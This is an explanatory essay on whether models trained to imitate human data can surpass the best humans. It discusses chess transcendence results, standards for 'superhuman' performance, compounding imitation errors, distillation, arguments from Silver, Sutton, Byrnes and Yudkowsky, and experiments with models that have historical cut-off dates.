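# Whether models trained to imitate human data can surpass the best humans

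## What does it mean for an imitator to surpass the best humans?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin their training by predicting text that people wrote. Several game-playing programs began by predicting the moves of human players. Both are forms of imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce what people or other demonstrators said or did in the same situation. If such a model could not do better than the people it learned from, that would limit what developers can expect from more human data. People disagree about whether it can, partly because they have different training methods in mind and partly because "better than humans" has several meanings.

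### From prediction to action

A language model is first trained on a large body of text, which software splits into tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters). The model receives the tokens up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a loss, the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the writer actually used. The loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and becomes large as the probability approaches zero. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, then repeats the step across the whole body of text. Gradually the model's probabilities approach the frequencies with which people continue similar passages. A language model at this stage, before any reinforcement learning, is called a base model.

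The same procedure can be applied to chess, a smaller domain. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on human games from the online chess server Lichess. They wrote each game as a string of characters, beginning for instance "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the model learned to predict the next character. The training data contained only the moves and the result of each game, without the board or the rules.

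Other chess models take the board position as input. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced one called Maia, which predicts the move that the human player made, whereas most chess programs look for the move a player should make. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a successor, Maia-3, which was trained on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025 and also takes the players' ratings into account. The usual measure for such models is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model predicts the move that the human played. Maia-3's published accuracy, cited in *Matilda* (2026), is about 57%. The objective itself doesn't reward strong play, and on this measure a correctly predicted blunder counts as a success, while a winning move that the human overlooked counts as a failure.

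A separate program has to turn the model's probabilities into a move or a sentence. The simplest way is to sample. If the model gives three moves 50%, 30% and 20%, the program plays them about that often. A setting called temperature changes these odds by raising each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Temperature 1 leaves the odds unchanged. In this example, the leading move's share rises to about 66% at 0.5 and more than 99% at 0.1, and falls to about 44% at 1.5. Zhang and colleagues tested their chess models at temperatures from 0.001, which is nearly deterministic, to 1.5. At temperature 1 the model reproduces the whole spread of human behaviour, including mistakes, whereas near zero it almost always makes the human choice it predicts is most likely, which no individual player does consistently.

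### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a system using scores instead of human examples. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) defines it as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. The system makes an attempt, such as a complete game or a worked solution to a problem. A scoring procedure rates the result, and the training program makes the better-scored attempts more likely. An action that no demonstrator ever took can therefore become more likely, provided that the system tries it and it scores well. But a system whose attempts all fail has very little to learn from, which is one reason developers often begin with imitation.

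In self-play, a system learns by playing against copies of itself, and the rules of the game determine the score. The opponent improves as the system does, so the games remain useful even after the system reaches the level of the best human player. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) argues that self-play is not a kind of imitation, because the program observes directly whether it has won and so does not take its standard of success from human behaviour. People sometimes call it imitation because the system learns from recorded games.

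Search differs from both because it takes place at the time of decision and need not change the model. The chess engine Stockfish examines a tree of possible moves and replies, evaluates the positions at the ends of the branches and picks the move that does best against the opponent's strongest replies. A program can add search to a network whether the network learned from people or from self-play. DeepMind's AlphaZero used self-play in training and tree search during play, and reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go. Maia uses the same type of network without either. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg replaced the self-play games with human ones and removed the search, which left a predictor of human moves that they could aim at a particular level of skill.

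### Three questions about the ceiling

With these methods kept apart, the dispute over a human ceiling becomes three disputes.

In pure imitation, a model learns only from human examples, with no score for its results and no search when it acts. Temperature is a borderline case because it changes the model's behaviour without adding information, but it is reasonable to count it as part of imitation if one reports the setting. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note that designers do not generally intend an imitating agent to outperform its expert, though some methods add mechanisms for correcting a flawed expert. This describes designers' aims and does not establish what their models can do.

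Developers train some systems to imitate humans first and then improve them with reinforcement learning. Examples include AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program to beat top professionals, and current language models that are trained further on tasks whose answers a program can check. Such a system's success does not show what imitation alone would have achieved, or that the human data was unnecessary, since the later training may have depended on starting from imitation.

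AlphaZero, which was trained without human data, showed that human examples are unnecessary in games with exact rules and a clear winner, but its results don't show the same for medicine or law.

The argument that language models cannot exceed human ability because they learn from human text is about pure imitation, but people often apply it to products that have also had a great deal of reinforcement learning. The source of the score used in reinforcement learning also matters. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) distinguishes models trained to treat human judgement as the truth from models trained against the real world. Cunningham thinks that the first kind rarely exceeds human expertise while the second can extend knowledge, and he treats the distinction as a continuum. Reinforcement learning can fall on either side, since the score can come from a human rater or a software test,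 but only the test can register an improvement that the rater would have missed.

### Four standards of "superhuman"

Cunningham's 2023 essay gives four standards for surpassing people, each of which compares a system's average squared error with a human benchmark. Squaring makes large errors count for more and stops one person's overestimates and underestimates from cancelling out. In the formulas below, *a* is the correct answer to a question, *hᵢ* is person *i*'s answer, *n* is the number of people, and E is the average over questions.

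| Cunningham's label | The system's error must be no higher than that of | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average person | (1/*n*) Σ E[(*a* − *hᵢ*)²] |
| Medium | the crowd's average answer | E[(*a* − (1/*n*) Σ *hᵢ*)²] |
| Strong | the best individual overall | minᵢ E[(*a* − *hᵢ*)²] |
| Super-strong | the best individual on each question | E[minᵢ (*a* − *hᵢ*)²] |

Suppose that three people estimate the heights of three towers, in metres, and that two computer systems do the same.

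| | Tower 1 | Tower 2 | Tower 3 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True height | 50 | 60 | 70 | |
| Ana | 50 | 63 | 73 | 6 |
| Ben | 53 | 60 | 76 | 15 |
| Carla | 56 | 66 | 70 | 24 |
| Crowd's average answer | 53 | 63 | 73 | 9 |
| System X | 52 | 62 | 74 | 8 |
| System Y | 52 | 62 | 72 | 4 |

The average person's error is 15, the mean of 6, 15 and 24. System X, with an error of 8, beats the average person and the crowd but loses to Ana, whose error is 6. System Y beats Ana too, so it meets the strong standard. Ana knew the exact height of the first tower, Ben the second, and Carla the third. System Y fails the super-strong standard because someone who always asked the right person would make no error.

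Either the medium or the strong standard can be the harder one to meet. In the table, all the errors are overestimates, so averaging removes little of the error. Suppose Carla instead guesses 44 and 54 for the first two towers, and Ben guesses 64 for the third. Each person's errors are as large as before, but some are now underestimates. The crowd's average answers become 49, 59 and 69, with an average squared error of 1. System Y still beats the best individual but now loses to the crowd.

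In ordinary speech, "the best humans" comes closest to the strong standard, which includes everybody in the comparison. The human frontier is the best performance that any person has reached on a task. Zhang and colleagues use a narrower comparison group. They say a model achieves transcendence when its average reward is higher than that of the best demonstrator whose data trained it. If the demonstrators were weak amateurs, a model could transcend all of them and remain far below the human frontier. A claim that a model has surpassed "humans" must therefore specify which people and by which standard before anyone can assess it.

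Published claims that models surpass humans have often not compared them with the best humans. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined the human scores in SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks. The leading systems of the time had beaten the human baseline on six of them. For one task, deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the human score of 80% was an average across annotators. For most of the others, it was a majority vote, commonly of five crowdworkers, and on one task those workers had answered only 3% of the questions given to the systems. Beating such a baseline is weak evidence that a system surpasses the best individual. IBM's Deep Blue faced a harder test in 1997, when it played Garry Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion.

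Better-paid and better-chosen annotators would fix part of this, but on some tasks no choice of annotators would make super-strong performance possible, because human judgement defines the correct answer. Cunningham's examples are the meaning of a sentence, which is what readers understand it to be, and the moderation of online content, where a majority of raters or a senior employee decides. If the correct label is whatever a given employee decides on reflection, that employee's considered answer is always correct, so a system can match it but not beat it. When a model does come out ahead on such a task, Cunningham's explanation is either that people vary and the model is more consistent, or that the benchmark compared the model with amateurs while experts set the answers. He allows for rare exceptions, such as a grammatical sentence so contorted that no unprompted reader would find its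 meaning.

Many tasks that are scored against human judgments have correct answers that do not depend on those judgments. Most tests of image recognition use human labels, but whether a photograph shows a dog depends on what was in front of the camera, and people can get it wrong. Cunningham suggests taking new photographs of known objects, or blurring existing ones, so that the tester knows the truth independently of the labels. A model trained only on human labels could then, in principle, prove more accurate than every person. Chess does not need such tests because the result of a game does not depend on anyone's opinion of the moves.

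### Two opposed views

On one view, an imitator can at best approach the level of the people it copies. Silver and Sutton write that imitating humans, in isolation, "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics. They argue that human data cannot contain new theorems or technologies, because these lie outside existing human knowledge, so an agent has to discover them through its own interaction with the world. Silver, who played a central part in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, based on this view. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported that the company was valued at $5 billion.

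On the other view, training on human data can already produce better-than-human performance, or at least provide a base from which further training can reach it. Cunningham argues in a 2023 essay that imitation can easily meet the weak, medium and strong standards, because a model can average out people's errors and combine their specialities. He describes further mechanisms for meeting the super-strong standard but found no clear-cut examples. Others expect search and reinforcement learning, applied after imitation, to take a language model past the people whose text it learned from. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still believe that language models can go a long way.

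## Why would imitation stop at human level?

Zhang and colleagues, who trained the chess models described above, also proved that under certain conditions an imitator cannot beat its best demonstrator. The proof is only a few lines long and formalizes the common intuition that a copy cannot be better than the original.

### A perfect copy performs at the average

Suppose that *k* demonstrators answer questions, and that demonstrator *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*). For each question, chance picks one of them, all being equally likely, and that person's answer goes into the training data. The share of the data that pairs question *x* with answer *y* is then the average of the demonstrators' probabilities:

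*f̄*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*)

The model trains on this data with cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. With unlimited data and the capacity to represent any distribution, the model therefore learns *f̄* exactly.

Now let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the reward for giving answer *y* to question *x*. A demonstrator's overall reward, *R*(*fᵢ*), is the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by the probability of the answer, averaged over all the questions in the test. Because each probability is only multiplied by a fixed number, the reward of an average of distributions is the average of their rewards:

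*R*(*f̄*) = (1/*k*) Σ *R*(*fᵢ*) ≤ maxᵢ *R*(*fᵢ*)

The last step holds because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Zhang and colleagues call the result Proposition 1. If three chess players find the best move in 70%, 60% and 20% of positions, a perfect imitator of all three finds it in 50%, the average. The imitator would equal the best player only if all three were equally good.

This is consistent with the finding that a crowd's average answer can beat most of its members, because the imitator averages people's probabilities, not their answers. In the earlier example of the three towers, it would give each person's estimate a third of the time. Its average squared error would be 15, the same as the average person's, compared with 9 for the mean of the three estimates.

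### Which assumptions fail for text on the internet

The proof requires sampling the model's output from its unaltered probabilities. Developers can easily alter them, and Zhang and colleagues show that lowering the temperature is enough to exceed the limit in some cases. They also mention Decision Transformer, a model trained on sequences of actions labelled with the reward that followed. Users can give it a target higher than any reward in its training data, and it sometimes does better than the best example there. The labels, though, give it information about success that a pure imitator lacks.

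Equal weighting describes the internet poorly, because people choose which subjects they write about. Doctors write a large share of the text about medicine, so a model's answers to medical questions lean towards theirs. Across many subjects, this weighted mixture could outperform every contributor. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not hold if the weights vary with the question, and leave the analysis to future work. Uneven weights can also make answers worse, because the people who write most about a subject don't always know the most about it.

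The proof also assumes that all demonstrators face the same questions and that every possible question occurs in the training data. The second assumption fails even in chess, where most positions after about move 15 are new. A language model also receives many prompts that nobody has written before, so it has no human frequency to reproduce and must generalise from similar passages. Proposition 1 does not determine whether the result will be better or worse than what a person would have written. Zhang and colleagues say that extending their theory to reasoning, or to new combinations of familiar elements, would require dropping the assumption that test conditions match those in training.

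Unlimited data and capacity are also idealisations. Real models fit their data imperfectly, which will usually make them perform worse, though there is no mathematical reason that every deviation must be harmful.

Proposition 1 is therefore sound but narrow. It should hold approximately when the same people answer the same kind of question, the data is plentiful and the model samples at temperature 1. It does not establish a ceiling for language models in general, because their training data violates the condition on weights and their users commonly violate the condition on sampling.

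### Small errors that compound

In a long task, each decision affects which situations come next. An imitator that makes a small mistake may reach a situation its demonstrators never faced, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another. Similarly, a learner driver who had only ever watched someone keep to the middle of the lane wouldn't have seen how to steer back from the edge of the road.

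Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell put a number on this effect, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and let *ε* be the probability that the imitator departs from the expert's choice in the situations the expert normally meets. If *J* stands for total expected cost, then:

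*J*(imitator) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²*ε*

The formula contains *T* squared because a mistake can happen at any step and can spoil all the steps that remain. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step. At 1,000 steps the formula gives 1,000, which is the highest cost possible, so it no longer guarantees anything. Some tasks do show this quadratic growth, so no better bound can hold for all tasks.

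Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. The imitator attempts the task, the expert supplies the right action for every situation the imitator reached, and the program adds these to the data and trains again. The imitator's shortfall relative to the expert then grows in proportion to *T*, provided the expert could recover from a wrong action without much loss. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. But it needs an expert who can answer on request, which a fixed collection of text doesn't provide.

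Later theory has weakened the argument even without such an expert. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed imitators trained with the logarithmic loss, which language models also use. They assumed that the model can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and applies the same learned rule at every step. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the shortfall grows only in proportion to task length. If the expert's choices vary, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, but it disappears when mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense that DAgger requires. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall, measured as a share of the possible reward, did not increase with task length. The results for text generation were similar but less clear.

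People rarely write the same thing twice, so language falls under the less favourable case, but human text also contains many passages in which a writer notices and corrects a mistake, and these give a model some examples of recovery. The bound limits how far an imitator can fall below its expert and does not prevent it from doing better. Compounding errors are a reason to expect unreliable work on long tasks, but they would bring an imitator down to human level only if it would otherwise have been above it.

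### Copying the style of a stronger model

An early experiment with language models seemed to confirm that imitators fall short. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained open models to imitate ChatGPT, a much stronger model. The open models had 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and trained on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data, most of it conversations that users had posted online.

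The imitators picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and orderly lists but not its accuracy. About 70 crowdworkers compared their answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and mathematics, the imitators closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, and more imitation data did not help and sometimes made them worse. Crowdworkers without specialist knowledge could easily miss the imitators' errors.

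Imitation did transfer ability where the data covered the task. Training on about 6,000 examples that resembled one of the factual tests greatly improved the score on that test. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data, and Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should improve their base models instead of taking what they called the shortcut of imitation.

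These models are small and old by current standards, and later work on distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, had more success. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. The smaller models became much better at competition mathematics and programming but remained below R1. Written-out reasoning gives an imitator more to learn from than a finished answer. Neither experiment tested whether imitation stops at human level, because in both the imitator learned from another model and started far behind it.

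### Discoveries that nobody has made

The objection that human data cannot contain undiscovered theorems or technologies would apply even to an imitator that copies perfectly. Silver and Sutton illustrate it by imagining agents trained on human thought from different periods. An agent trained 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one trained 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that does not test its ideas against the world in this way will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

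They extend the point to reinforcement learning in which a person judges an action before its consequences are known. An agent trained on an expert's rating of a cake recipe learns what the expert expects to taste good, whereas an agent trained on reports from people who ate the cake learns how it tastes. Human feedback can therefore help a system surpass human judgment, as long as the feedback is based on results.

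A model trained on human data could in principle prove a theorem that no one has discovered, because new theorems follow from axioms and methods that are already in the textbooks. It would do this by recombining what it has learned, just as a model that has learned to add can add two numbers that no one has ever written side by side. A new drug, however, has to be tested in a trial, because reasoning over existing text can't establish whether it works. The argument from missing data is therefore stronger in the experimental sciences than in mathematics, although Silver and Sutton apply it to both.

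Even in mathematics, training a model to imitate people does not particularly favor correct new ideas over incorrect ones, because it does not reward a true statement that nobody wrote. Zhang and colleagues caution that their own result, which came from removing errors from human play, is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

But surpassing the best humans doesn't always require a discovery. A system could diagnose illnesses more accurately than any doctor by applying existing medical knowledge more consistently. Silver and Sutton's argument doesn't exclude that, and their cautious wording allows exceptions.

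### A snapshot of a person

People also improve with time, and a novice at a job may be an expert a few years later. Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that imitation captures what a person can do at a given moment but not how that person gets better. When training ends, developers freeze the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. To imitate months of human learning, the frozen model would have to use its temporary computations alone to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes in a learning system.

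In a thought experiment that nobody has carried out, Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks into its context window, the text it can read while answering. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the textbooks. The ideas build on one another, so a reader needs to understand matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. But the model has only a fixed number of layers in which to make sense of all that text each time it produces a token. A human student would spend weeks on the same books, and their brain would change as they learned.

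A commenter on the post objected that a model can write notes to itself. Each token it produces becomes input for the next step, so a long chain of notes allows many more successive steps of thought than one pass through the layers. Byrnes replied that the notes only add to the textbook, which the unchanged model must again read from scratch. Another commenter agreed that there is a limit but attributed it to the transformer's design rather than to imitation, since imitation training might also produce the ability to learn in a network with suitable lasting memory.

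In a limited sense, imitation can reproduce the process of improving, not just a fixed level of skill. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin et al., 2022) trained a transformer to imitate the full learning histories of reinforcement-learning programs on many tasks, from clumsy first attempts to competent play. Given a new task, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next with its weights frozen, and it needed fewer attempts than the programs it had copied.

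The method has serious limits. Laskin and colleagues note that most tasks of interest have long episodes, which their models could not handle. According to *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024), producing enough histories can take thousands of separate training runs, and the ability to learn in context may fade as training continues. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, observe that such models also inherit the weaknesses of the algorithms they imitate, including their slow rate of improvement. To help the model depart from the imitated algorithm's behavior, they had to add planning, in which the model simulates the outcomes of possible actions before choosing one.

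Byrnes considers the 2022 result misleading. He argues that an imitator can improve faster than its teacher without having learned how to learn, just as a person who has watched a friend spend an hour working out how to win a video game can then win it in minutes. He suggests a stricter test, which is to cut off the training histories while the teacher is still improving and see whether the imitator goes on to strategies that the teacher had not yet found. If it did, the snapshot argument would be much weaker.

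Until then, the argument is a plausible account of a real weakness. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (Lampinen, 2026) describes a growing sense that AI is furthest behind people in areas such as continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills over time. Developers can retrain a model on its own recent work, but Byrnes would credit any resulting improvement to the retraining procedure rather than to imitation. His argument is also about whether a model can keep learning, not how capable it is at the start, so a frozen model that had absorbed the skills of many experts could still outperform each of them on tasks that require no further learning.

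## Does predicting human text require more than human ability?

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of AI, argued that GPT models, OpenAI's family of language models, are predictors rather than imitators. He said predicting what somebody will write can take more ability than writing it. He rejects the idea that the people who wrote the training text set a limit on what a model can learn from it.

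### Why prediction can be harder than writing

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, with the smaller one first. Whoever made the list chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right meets the product first and has to find the factors. After 8,633 the next number is 89, because 89 × 97 = 8,633. A model that gives each of the 25 primes below 100 an equal chance has a loss of ln 25, or about 3.2, on that number. A model that can factor has a loss close to zero. With primes hundreds of digits long, no existing computer could do the factoring, though making the list would still be easy.

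Yudkowsky argues that the best possible score at prediction does not depend on the writer's ability, though he doesn't expect language models to factor such numbers. To a lesser degree, ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. Scientific papers report results that surprised the scientists, and news stories give share prices that no trader foresaw. An essay may have taken a week to write, but the model has only a fixed amount of computation to predict each token. Predicting people's mistakes can also take more skill than making them.

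Yudkowsky's argument doesn't contradict the proof that a perfect copy performs at the average of its demonstrators, because he is writing about the ability needed to produce the output, and the proof is about the output's quality. A model might need exceptional skill to predict which blunder a chess player will make, but it would still play that blunder when sampled at temperature 1.

### Brahe's record of Mars

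*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the argument to astronomy. Its example is Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never found the laws that govern their motion. Johannes Kepler used Brahe's records to discover that planets move in ellipses, and this discovery inspired Newton's theory of gravitation.

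A model trained only on texts written up to 1601 could be made to predict each entry in Brahe's journal without having seen any mention of him before. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every 26 months it appears to move backwards for some weeks as the Earth overtakes it. A model that only continued the eastward drift would predict badly at each turn. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers to lower the loss, would strengthen any part of the network that helped to predict when the turn would come. It would not matter that Brahe did not know the law governing the planet's motion, because what he wrote down depended on where the planet was.

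The example shows that knowledge a writer lacked can help predict what they wrote, but not that training would discover Kepler's ellipses. Astronomers before Kepler could already predict the turns roughly by combining circles, and a network could remove most of its loss by learning something equivalent. Kepler abandoned a circular theory of Mars because it missed some of Brahe's positions by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. An error that small would change only the last digits of an entry. The loss counts every token equally, and those digits would be a tiny fraction of a training set full of sermons, letters and law books.

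The website claims only that surpassing humans in this way is possible in principle. It treats whether present architectures and data are good enough as a separate question, and describes current language models as "not quite there yet".

### What a model has learned and what it writes

A model that had worked out how a planet moves might still give a worse answer when asked about it directly than when completing a record of an observation. Cunningham illustrates this with two prompts about Venus. The model should follow "Q: where will Venus be on June the 16th?" with the answer a person would give, based on the astronomy that people know. It should follow "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" with what an observer would have recorded, which depends on the planet's real position. If the model had picked up a regularity unknown to astronomers, it would do better on the second prompt.

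The same model, if asked whether any such regularity exists, should answer that none is known, as a scientist of the time would. To find it, researchers would have to collect many predictions of the second kind and look for the pattern themselves. Cunningham offers this only as a hypothetical.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that to predict text well, a model has to understand the thoughts, feelings and circumstances that produced it. Such a model could then work out how people with given characteristics behave, including combinations of characteristics that no real person has. A user could ask what somebody of great insight and wisdom would do, and the model could extrapolate an answer from the data of ordinary people. Sutskever expected this to work "to a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely.

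Extrapolation of this kind is plausible where the data contains poor, good and excellent work on similar problems, because the model can learn what distinguishes them and might go slightly beyond the best examples. It is less plausible for wisdom greater than any human's. Most descriptions of people with such wisdom come from writers who lacked it, so the request may produce only the style of a sage. A prompt that announces a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, has a similar weakness. A correct proof would fit the prompt, but the real papers that open with this claim have been wrong, so an accurate model would predict another wrong one.

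One critic of Sutskever's view makes a milder version of Silver and Sutton's argument about learning from the world. The critic argues that models learn quickly from text because people have already condensed their findings into it, and that learning by observing the world directly is slower. On this account, progress becomes harder near human ability but does not stop.

### Does a hard task produce a capable system?

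Yudkowsky concluded that, because the training task is harder than being a human, it would be surprising if GPT models ended up thinking as humans do. Several readers objected that the difficulty of a task is weak evidence of how well a particular system will do at it. One of them imagined a rock-paper-scissors player who sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the cipher, which might be harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a program that ignores the encrypted message and plays at random still wins a third of the time. Similarly, a language model can reach a fairly low loss without performing any of the feats required for a perfect score.

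Another reader compared models with brains, which also devote part of their effort to predicting sensory input. Predicting it perfectly would require understanding everything observable, and no person comes close. Networks, like people, have limited resources, and a network of limited size gains little by trying to predict random slips. The most efficient way to predict systematic errors may be to reproduce the reasoning that led to them, in which case the predictor ends up thinking somewhat like the person who made them.

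A model asked to predict how a news story will end can predict the outcome directly, or it can write out the reasoning of a person thinking about the question and adopt that person's conclusion. If the second method is more accurate, a significant part of the model's ability comes from reasoning steps it learned from people, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. The reader who proposed this comparison thought each method had strengths, since models also learn patterns in the news that people do not notice. The reader agreed that a model near perfect prediction would have almost no use for human reasoning steps, but expected AI to transform the world well before that point.

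A defender of Yudkowsky replied that he was addressing a cruder belief, held by some skilled engineers, that even an enormous network must stop at human level because the internet is at human level. The prime-number example refutes that belief and so removes one reason to expect a ceiling, but experiments are needed to determine how much a model of a given size learns.

### Comparing people and models at prediction

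Language models overtook people some years ago at predicting the next token, the task they are trained on. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked people to guess the next token in passages from the web. They were right about 29% of the time, compared with about 49% for GPT-3, which was released in 2020. In a second experiment, participants judged how likely different tokens were, and the researchers used these judgments to estimate a loss for humans. People did worse than even the smaller versions of GPT-3 in both experiments.

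Those models were still far below educated adults at mathematics and programming. They predicted text better than the participants largely because they had learned common patterns in web text, such as which phrase usually follows another, and because the participants had little practice at the task. The result shows that human ability does not limit how well a model can predict text. But superhuman prediction implies little about other skills, since most tokens are routine and only a few depend on getting a hard problem right.

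BrainBench concentrates on predictions that matter, the results of neuroscience experiments. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes the test. Each question pairs the abstract of a recent paper with an altered version that has the same background and methods but a different result. The neuroscientists chose the version they thought was real, and a model's choice was the version it assigned the higher probability. Fifteen models averaged 81% and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Among the fifth of human answers with the highest self-reported expertise, accuracy rose only to 66%.

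The models did much worse when the researchers removed the background and methods, so they were not merely spotting awkward wording in the result. The researchers also found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. This is good evidence that training on scientific text can teach regularities that most specialists do not use when they judge a result. But the study compared the models with the average expert, not with the best one or with a group deciding together. Choosing between two finished abstracts is also easier than proposing an experiment or explaining its outcome, and somebody already knew the answer, unlike in a forecasting contest.

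### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran an experiment close to the Brahe example. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's mechanics, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. They then trained it briefly to output the force on a planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. If the model had learned Newton's law, the formula would have been the same everywhere:

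*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The model instead produced a different law of gravity, with its own errors, for each planetary system, according to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers, thinks models cannot yet infer a general account of the world from sparse data.

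A network can continue an ellipse accurately without representing the force that causes it, just as Kepler described the ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that a model learns the underlying law by learning to predict well, but not against the claim that a model could predict Mars better than Brahe. Learning the law matters when conditions change, because a formula fitted to one planetary system will fail in another, while Newton's law applies to both. However, the transformer was small and was trained only on coordinates, so the result may not apply to a large model also trained on text about physics.

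### Models with a historical cut-off date

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. This would show whether training on human text can lead to an idea the text does not contain.

A model trained on the modern web is unsuitable because it has already read the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) illustrates this with a small test in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to identify which of two theories reinterpreted the existing evidence. The test used three episodes from the history of science and two that the researchers constructed. With the original names, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced every name but kept the statistics, its accuracy fell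 to 48%, about chance. It still recognised relativity every time, because renaming the variables did not disguise the formula. Memory probably does not account for the whole drop, since accuracy also fell on the two constructed episodes, from 83% to 25%.

Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918, lists others, including Ranke-4B, a set of models with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. The most direct attempt at Hassabis's test is Machina Mirabilis, which the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. According to 张, Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which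 is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, producing plausible period language about physics without understanding how the phenomena were related. Hla had also supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, so even a success on general relativity would have started from one of Einstein's own ideas.

A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) measured the model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events in bits per byte, which is its loss adjusted for text length. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found a similar rise around the cut-off dates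 of TypewriterLM, which was trained on text from before 1913, and other historical models. Part of the increase may come from unfamiliar names and vocabulary, so these measurements do not isolate the models' ability to predict events.

According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, a user asked talkie whether a second world war was coming. It answered that the madness of 1914–1918 had passed, though it also warned of lingering hostility in Europe. A thoughtful writer of 1930 might have said the same. But the training data accidentally included some facts about the Second World War, and the model could recall a few of them. Its answer to a direct question was therefore a poor guide to what it had stored, as Cunningham's Venus prompts would suggest.

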